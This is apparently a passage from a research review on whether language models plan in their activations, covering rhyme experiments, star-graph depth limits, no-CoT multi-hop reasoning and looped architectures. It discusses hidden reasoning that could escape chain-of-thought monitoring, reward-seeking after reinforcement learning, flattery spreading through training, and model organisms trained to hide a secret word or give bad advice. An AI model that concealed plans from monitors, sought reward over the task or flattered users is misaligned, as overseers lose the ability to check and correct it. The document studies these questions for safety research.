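Researchers can at least measure how a trait spreads. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology applies to training. If s is how strongly an answer shows some trait, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, then for a trait visible in the answer itself

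change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. The flattering share rises to 24%, and the covariance between flattery and the multiplier, ω, is 0.04, which equals the rise. The reward can cause this without measuring flattery, as long as it favours answers that tend to flatter. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints. But ω can be calculated only after the update, so the equation can account for a change but not predict it. It also applies equally to goals, habits and turns of phrase.

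The evidence that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seekers is mixed. Meinke, who co-authored both the o3 study and the Apollo framework, thinks current models fairly consistently seek reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The training of o3 and Olmo 3 differed in too many ways to say why the results differ. To test whether the variety of training tasks matters, researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total number of updates, and compare how much each copy's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader.

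## Do language models plan ahead before they write?

A language model writes one token at a time, and its designers do not build in a planner. Any planning it does is a learned by-product of ordinary training, which is mostly predicting the next token of existing text. The chess network Leela chooses a move based partly on activations that represent its likely later moves. Latent planning in a language model would be similar, with activations that represent later words influencing the words the model writes now.

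### Why predicting the next token can reward planning

Suppose a text begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and a model predicts that the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.7, "bookkeeper" with 0.2 and "clerk" with 0.1. The next token is an article, so the best prediction gives "an" a probability of 0.7. A model that hasn't predicted the noun can only rely on "a" being more common than "an". So the training loss rewards a model for looking past the next token whenever that token depends on a later one. Such dependence is common because people plan what they write. A poet who wants to end a line on "night" chooses the words before it to fit, and a model can predict those words better if it also predicts the ending. When the model writes its own verse, it can use the same kind of prediction as a plan.

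Training can also reward preparation that doesn't help predict the next token. Attention lets the model read activations from earlier positions, so gradient descent adjusts what it stores at each position partly to reduce errors further on, which is called pre-caching. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, blocked this training signal in tiny models trained on children's stories. The models' loss was 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal training, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 8% to 3.7%. Preparation evidently helps, but much of it isn't planning. For example, a position might just record which token came before it, as in the counting circuit of Gibson and colleagues.

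A model can also seem to look ahead without preparing anything. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which the information that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones. In models about the size of GPT-2, the evidence mostly favoured breadcrumbs, though pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, an open model with two billion weights. The features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it is for general text, but a predictor trained on all kinds of text would give little weight to a feature that matters only in verse.

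How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text generated from a grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained on path-finding stored more about later ones.

### The rabbit couplet

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test because the first line restricts the last word of the second several words before the model writes it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then pick a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

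The researchers used a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the model's calculations with features that people can label. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme, which then activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable.

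When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the model ended the line with "green", but only if they made the edit at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

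This is good evidence that the model can write towards a chosen word, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have missed the features. Adding a word also creates an unusually strong plan, so the 70% doesn't measure how strongly the model's own plans affect what it writes.

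Having two candidate endings makes this look more like search than most of the earlier examples. However, Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model works out a line for each ending and compares the lines. The model may have chosen "rabbit" simply because "carrot" in the first line made it more likely.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit result into a general definition. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

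- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to it.

The first condition rules out information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The second rules out cases such as "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so "Austin" doesn't influence the word before it.

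The accountant sentence can meet both conditions, because "accountant" requires "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested sentences like this on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. All of them usually produced "a" when it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, never produced "an". The 4-billion and 8-billion models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion model got more than 80% of these cases right.

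In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". When the researchers set these features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither edit made much difference where "a" was correct, presumably because a model can produce "a" by default.

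Hanna and Ameisen also considered two simpler explanations. One is that a feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, without any intermediate step. When they froze all the other features, so that only this direct effect remained, the edits had much less effect. The other is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible in another of their tasks, where the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" before writing "1". Smaller models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog". They had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb, so they met the first condition but not the second.

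These results are convincing, but the plan extends only one word beyond the next word. The second condition is also easiest to meet here, because the training loss directly rewards choosing the right article.

### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when the same models had to complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it generally began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Features that detect an approaching line ending then made it attend back to the first line and copy the rhyming sound. A model can therefore rhyme well without planning, by retrieving the sound only when the line is about to end.

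At the end of the first line, the researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they met the first condition. The edit also changed the words in the middle of the second line, but with the edit still in place, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words in advance.

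Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations for lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" without steering. When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it ended the line with "sun and rain" instead.

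To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model had prepared for the rhyme, it should complete "And stood for years, enduring" with a word like "trick" more often than chance. Every model passed this test, and lines written under steering did about as well as ordinary ones. They conclude that latent planning is universal and already present in models with one billion weights, the smallest they tested.

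The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test can detect even a slight preparation for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left their edit on, so it could produce the new rhyme whatever words came before, which might hide a small effect. But the filled-in word may match for reasons other than planning, because a second line on the same subject as the first will favour some of the same words, and the steering may introduce a subject along with a sound. The most likely explanation is that many open models lean slightly towards a rhyme as they write, but few build a line around a particular word.

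Steering at the last word of the first line is also weak evidence of a plan. In the early layers, the activations there mostly encode the word itself, so changing them resembles changing the word in the prompt. The model would then rhyme with the new word even if it computed the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

### What the probes missed

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information probes can extract from a model with the information the model uses. They trained linear probes on the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, to predict a couplet's rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. Probes looking that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies in ordinary text, but did far better in couplets. The probes' advantage at the line break over the next position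 grew with model size in all three families, rising in Gemma-3 from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

Judging by the probes alone, larger models in every family seem to plan before starting the second line. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, copying activations from, for example, a line ending in "fear" to one ending in "fright". If the model then wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", the copied activations had redirected the rhyme. The table gives the percentage of completions redirected by copying the activations at every layer for one position.

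| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, where patching the best single layer redirected 63% of its rhymes. Patching the last word worked well up to about layer 30, then stopped working as patching the line break began to work, so the rhyme information had moved from the last word to the line break. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of this information. Patching only the path through these heads redirected 57% of rhymes, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole layer, while patching random sets of heads had no effect. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and the single-layer result varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

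In the other models, the line break probably contains the rhyme because it attends to the word before it. A probe can read this information there even though the model later goes back to the original word for it. The Sokoban probe for the agent's next box had the same weakness. So a probe that becomes more accurate with scale doesn't show that planning increases too.

Patching shows where a model stores the rhyme, but that doesn't establish whether the model plans ahead. A model could plan without using the line break, by choosing a word while it reads "fright" or halfway through the next line. Using the line break doesn't guarantee a plan either, since Gemma-3-27B might store only a sound there. Ma and Rui did not test whether the stored rhyme affects the words leading up to the rhyming word. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break works in both Gemma-3-27B and the older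 Gemma 2 9B, so size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break.

An edit's position affects what it can show about planning. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to replicate the rabbit result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, adding a feature for "around" raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only at the token just before the rhyme. The first version of the paper called this token the planning site. A correction in July 2026 withdrew the name and reported that the same edit has no effect at the line break in these models. By the token before the rhyme, the model has already received the rest of the line, so an edit there can't show that the rhyme influenced the earlier words.

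### How far ahead does written reasoning look?

A model might select its final answer before it starts writing a chain of thought. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at each point in a chain of thought to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning.

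In one task, the models had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, and they solved it by going through the list in writing. With one digit left to check, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. On general-knowledge questions, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. But these early predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave without writing any reasoning, so they look more like initial guesses than the result of a plan.

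Predictions of the reasoning itself also became less accurate with distance. In the trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that. Predicting further ahead was easier in tasks with repetitive solutions. Probes could estimate the length of the reasoning in the digit task, but that length depends on the length of the list, which is available to the model from the start. They did poorly in a task where the length depended on a route through a graph.

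Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a short planning horizon. The digit task supports the narrower claim that the models haven't computed the result before they write the steps. Someone adding up a long column of figures has a complete plan before knowing the total, and a model could likewise have a method before it has computed the result. The length and next-token probes are more relevant to whether the model has planned its steps. But all this evidence comes from probes, which may miss a plan stored in a different form. The experiments are good evidence that these models use their written steps to reach the answer, but weaker evidence that they have no outline of those steps.

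### Do open models understate what larger models do?

The open models that researchers have studied in most detail are fairly small, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with size, forward planning first. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own mechanism, so models learn it only after exhausting easier ways to reduce the loss. Next-token training may also encourage planning less. If a model predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an", much as it supplied the correct earlier nodes in the star graphs. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which should reward planning more. Frontier models are larger than the Qwen-3 models in these experiments and are trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they could plan considerably more.

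Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence of planning in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, when they repeated the rabbit experiment in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

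The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, including "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can also contain invented details, so the edit is better evidence than their text. The result shows that the line break influences the ending in Opus 4.6, but it is weaker evidence of backward planning, because the example keeps the words "His hunger was like a". It also comes from a single couplet that Anthropic had published in March 2025. Opus 4.6 may have seen that couplet in training, so new ones would make a better test.

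*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study of Claude models, suggests that the need for such representations depends on the task. It measures how much each activation tends to raise the probability of each word, now or later, averaged over many texts. At any moment, a small set of unspoken words stands out. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with complex internal reasoning. Couplets may therefore be a poor guide to how much a large model plans on harder problems. However, the model doesn't necessarily plan to write these unspoken words. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" were active, but it wrote neither.

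Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 70-billion-weight Llama model barely used the line break, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B did use it. The studies of Claude also used different tools from most studies of open models, and concentrated on examples where their tools worked. Current evidence supports short-range planning in some open models and planning across a line of verse in at least one Claude model. It doesn't support the claim that frontier models plan little, since nobody has run the tests of both conditions on them across a large and varied set of tasks. The question matters for safety because developers partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought to notice harmful plans, and a model that could plan several steps ahead in its activations would not need to write its plans down.

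## How well do small trained networks predict frontier models?

Most networks that researchers have analysed in detail are thousands of times smaller than the language models in everyday use. Researchers can test whether size matters by giving small and large models the same task. Xu and colleagues did this in *The Depth Ceiling*, using the star graphs that small transformers often fail to learn.

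### The same task at every size

The model had to name the first node on the path to the goal without writing out any steps. The researchers controlled how many steps the answer required by changing the number of nodes in each branch. Each training run used graphs of a single depth, so the model couldn't learn short problems first and build on them. Training gave it the correct first node but not the steps in between.

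A model that guesses will be right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. They counted a depth as solved if skill was clearly above zero for at least one of five branch counts.

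| Model | Weights | Examples | Deepest graphs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 1.6 million | 100,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 10,000 | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 10,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 2,000 | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 2,000 | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 100 | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | unpublished | 3, in the prompt | 7 steps |

The larger Qwen 3 model has 20,000 times as many weights as the small transformer but handles only two more steps. Size helped more with the number of branches. The small transformer never learned graphs with ten branches, while even the 7-billion-weight model solved them perfectly at three steps. Making the small transformer wider, or four times as deep, didn't enable it to handle four steps.

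The comparison is less controlled than it appears in the table. The larger models received far fewer examples, mainly because of cost. A hundred examples are hardly enough to teach GPT-4o a five-step procedure from scratch, and it could already do four steps without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore probably strengthened a method GPT-4o had learned in pretraining, whereas the small transformer had to discover one.

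The limits also vary with the number of branches, with no obvious pattern. At five steps, the larger Qwen 3 model was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o failed only with four. Luck may therefore partly determine whether a training run finds the strategy, and more runs might raise the limit a little.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

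Models trained directly on six-step graphs did no better than chance, yet some models trained on five-step graphs performed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps. The models could therefore carry out longer procedures than they could learn through direct training.

Their mistakes on these deeper graphs suggest that they work backwards from the goal. Suppose the correct branch runs from the start, 4, to the goal, 5, as 4 → 1 → 8 → 5. A model that works backwards from 5 but stops a step too early will answer 8 instead of 1. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of errors were of this kind, on the correct branch but too close to the goal. In the small transformer, attention also moved back along the correct branch from layer to layer when there were four or five branches. This is consistent with the errors, but the evidence is only correlational.

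In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the path backwards from the goal before answering. After about 20 training updates, all the Qwen models solved graphs of 20 steps, the longest tested. But this control changed two things at once, giving the models room to write and showing them every step during training.

Another experiment suggests that demonstrations help even when the model no longer writes out the steps. Xu and colleagues taught the small transformer to write the path backwards, then removed the written nodes one at a time until only the answer remained. On graphs with two branches, it could then solve six-step paths in a single forward pass, compared with three-step paths when it had to find the strategy by itself. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps. The transformer's design therefore allows deeper planning than it learned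 without demonstrations, though only on the simplest graphs.

Fixing the depth makes the result easier to interpret but makes the experiment less like ordinary training. Text on the internet contains easy and hard versions of many problems. Mixing difficulties allowed the small transformers of Saparov and colleagues to search much further ahead. The limit of five steps therefore applies when a model gets no help from easier problems. Real training may often provide that help, at least where harder problems only repeat the steps of easier ones.

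### Newer models without written reasoning

Tests of newer models mostly use chains of facts instead of star graphs. For instance, "Who is the spouse of the singer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question because a model has to recall the singer and then the spouse. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports that language models that had learned two invented facts separately failed to combine them without writing out the steps.

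Experiments on small networks also suggested that progress would be slow. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on questions with two to four hops. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the data needed but didn't eliminate the problem.

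Larger models have still improved quickly. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions about real facts without a chain of thought (CoT). In an informal test with 24 prompts, Subramani found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle about four or five hops, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

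One set of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a capital city's airport is named after. Each row of the table adds another step to finding the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100 | 30 |
| The last capital down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
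| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the answers. It also wrote no reasoning. Its accuracy fell steadily, as we would expect if each hop adds another chance of failure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a broader test from September 2026, with 37 sets of tasks. Astra scored 100% on lookup tasks of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, rose from 1% to 55%, but the Sudoku score rose only from 25% to 31%.

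The same test puts Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But Astra scored almost perfectly on ten sets of tasks, which left too few difficult ones to fit a reliable curve, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the best estimate was 2.5 hours. The scores on individual tasks are much better evidence of improvement than any single time horizon.

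Unlike the GPT-5.4 results, these show that a frontier model can now carry out at least ten steps of some procedures in its activations. However, a lookup task specifies which chain to follow, while solving a star graph also requires discovering that the search should start from the goal. Astra's perfect score therefore shows progress in executing a procedure, but it is weaker evidence on whether training on final answers can discover one.

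### Loops and better prediction

Astra reportedly has a looped design, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token. The Sokoban network does something similar before each move, but it also carries a separate hidden state from one move to the next, which Astra doesn't do between tokens. Subramani suggests that looping lets a model retrieve facts from its early layers several times, which would help with multi-hop questions.

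*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that Astra's computation is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The post's guess is that this means three or four loops. Even a modest increase in depth could matter. The post cites a rough estimate, from experiments on open models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, enough to raise it from 3 minutes to 19.

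That calculation is only suggestive. According to the post, the experiments behind the estimate had several confounders, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not with GPT-5.5, which had the 3-minute horizon.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and co-workers, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that lower perplexity also improves a model's ability to reason without written steps, as do some changes to the model's design. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also presents evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability.

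The link may exist because written solutions often skip steps, so a model can predict the next line better if it works out the missing ones internally. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by training a looped model and an ordinary model to the same perplexity and comparing how they perform without written reasoning.

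The number of loops matters because developers may be able to increase it. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the method and extending it. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that making an ordinary model larger also adds hidden computation before each token.

Redwood Research has proposed that companies report a common measure. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* bases the measure on the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as written reasoning. By that measure, a 32-layer model looped twice is about as deep as an ordinary 64-layer one.

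### Has the search moved into the text?

Reinforcement learning on frontier models usually lets the model write before it answers. This makes the discovery problem easier, because the model can take one step, read the result and choose the next. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning because they wanted to measure what a model can discover without writing.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. It compares the trend in time horizons without written reasoning to an earlier trend for software tasks, on which models could reason in writing. Time horizons on the software tasks doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as those without written reasoning. The two trends come from different tasks, so written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The analysis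 also predates Astra's results.

Saparov and colleagues had small transformers carry out a depth-first search in text. The text recorded the branches already visited, so each forward pass only had to choose the next step.

A model can write out steps without searching. In the twenty-step control of Xu and colleagues, the model wrote a single path back from the goal without comparing alternatives. A reasoning model meets the 2019 definition more clearly when it writes down two approaches, works out where each leads and chooses the better one. The optimizer is then the model and its text together. The candidates are in the text, but the model may judge which is better in its activations before writing that judgement down, and the objective behind the judgement may also be in the activations.

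Researchers could test how much of the selection happens in the text by editing it. If a model has written that its first approach fails and its second works, they could swap the verdicts and let the model continue. If it then chose the first approach, the written verdict would be part of the search. If it still chose the second, its activations would probably contain a separate evaluation, or it would have checked the approaches again.

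A long chain of thought could improve a model's answer partly through its length, regardless of what the words mean. The September test of Astra added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to some prompts as filler. Counting to 500 raised its score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from a baseline of 77%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel.

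The evidence therefore suggests that search has partly moved into text. Written reasoning let models carry out searches they had not learned to do internally, but Astra can do more of this work in its activations than earlier models could. If that continues, the internal mechanisms found in small networks could become more relevant to frontier models.

### Are fine-tuned model organisms fair stand-ins?

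The networks that play Sokoban and chess learned their tasks from scratch. Researchers usually make model organisms from large language models by fine-tuning, a short period of extra training for an existing model. This saves much computation, but it may leave traces that ordinary training would not.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 such organisms with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, to hide a secret word or to prefer cats. The researchers ran each model on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. They then averaged the difference in activations across the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

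That difference revealed what the model had been trained on, even though the text was unrelated to that training. When Minder and colleagues translated the difference into words for a model trained on false baking facts, they got "culinary". They also strengthened the difference while the model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the baking model began to write about cake.

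To measure how informative these traces are, researchers gave them to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. With the traces and five prompts to the models, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no traces did so for 39%. The first agent described the training in detail for 30% of the organisms, and the second for 1%.

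The traces seem to come from overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always representing baking, whatever the input. Minder and colleagues replaced this constant part of the activations with the original model's. As expected, the models then predicted the fine-tuning documents less well, but two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better, which suggests that the constant signal had been making those two worse at it.

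Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left little or no trace of this kind. An interpretability method that succeeds on a narrowly fine-tuned model may therefore fail on a frontier model, because it detected the topic of the training documents rather than the goal the model learned from them.

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data. One ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose. But the mixing also made models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Using fewer fine-tuning documents had the same drawback, and a method that suppresses unwanted concepts during training helped only a little. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as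 possible while checking that the organism still has the intended property.

This problem doesn't arise for the Sokoban network, which has no earlier version to compare with. Højmark and colleagues' o3 experiments are partly protected because both copies of the model were given documents about graders, so a general focus on graders should affect both equally. Marks and colleagues' reward-model organism is more exposed. Its training included many documents on one unusual subject, so the three teams that uncovered its objective may have had an easier task than auditors of an ordinary frontier model would.

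### What transfers from small networks?

The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives a reason to expect little transfer. If large models search by combining heuristics that vary with context, the circuit a toy network uses for chess may reveal almost nothing about how a larger model plans something else. The post compares this to studying how babies plan hand movements in order to understand how an adult would plan to take over the world.

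The post also makes the testable prediction that small networks trained on problems with a standard algorithm, such as mazes, are unlikely to learn to apply the same step repeatedly. This prediction has not held up well. The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues climbs one level per layer, and the Sokoban network extends its routes with the same weights in every round. Both networks fall short of a textbook search and also use heuristics, but each contains this kind of repeated procedure.

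Language models look more like what the post expected. Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many overlapping heuristics, and most open models plan rhymes weakly if at all. This contrast may strengthen the case against transfer, since small networks are a poor guide to large models if they learn clean procedures where large models learn messy ones. But the small networks differ in more than size, since each trained on a single task and could devote all its weights to it. Researchers also have much better tools for finding a procedure in a million weights than in a hundred billion, so large models may contain clean procedures that nobody has found.

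One reader of the post objected that a large model has room to repeat a general search procedure in every layer, and that this would be worthwhile if it lowered the loss on many tasks. The post's author doubted that this was a good use of space but was very uncertain. The author's argument is weaker for a model that loops through the same layers, because such a model stores the procedure only once.

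The other reader accepted that findings from toy models may not carry over directly, but thought that researchers who can't yet explain how any network plans should start with simple ones. That is a good argument if methods and concepts transfer even when circuits don't, and some methods and concepts have transferred. For example, the Sokoban experiments showed that a probe can read information a network hardly uses, and Ma and Rui later found the same problem in much larger language models.

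Some patterns of learning also transfer. On star graphs, the small transformer and the fine-tuned Qwen models both first learned to name any neighbour of the start node, which is no better than guessing a branch. They then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or made no further progress. A researcher who had seen only the small transformer could have predicted this pattern for models thousands of times larger, but not the depth at which those models would fail.

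Numerical limits are hard to predict even from other frontier models. The group that tested Astra had used models released up to April 2026 to predict that time horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra probably passed 7 minutes in September 2026.
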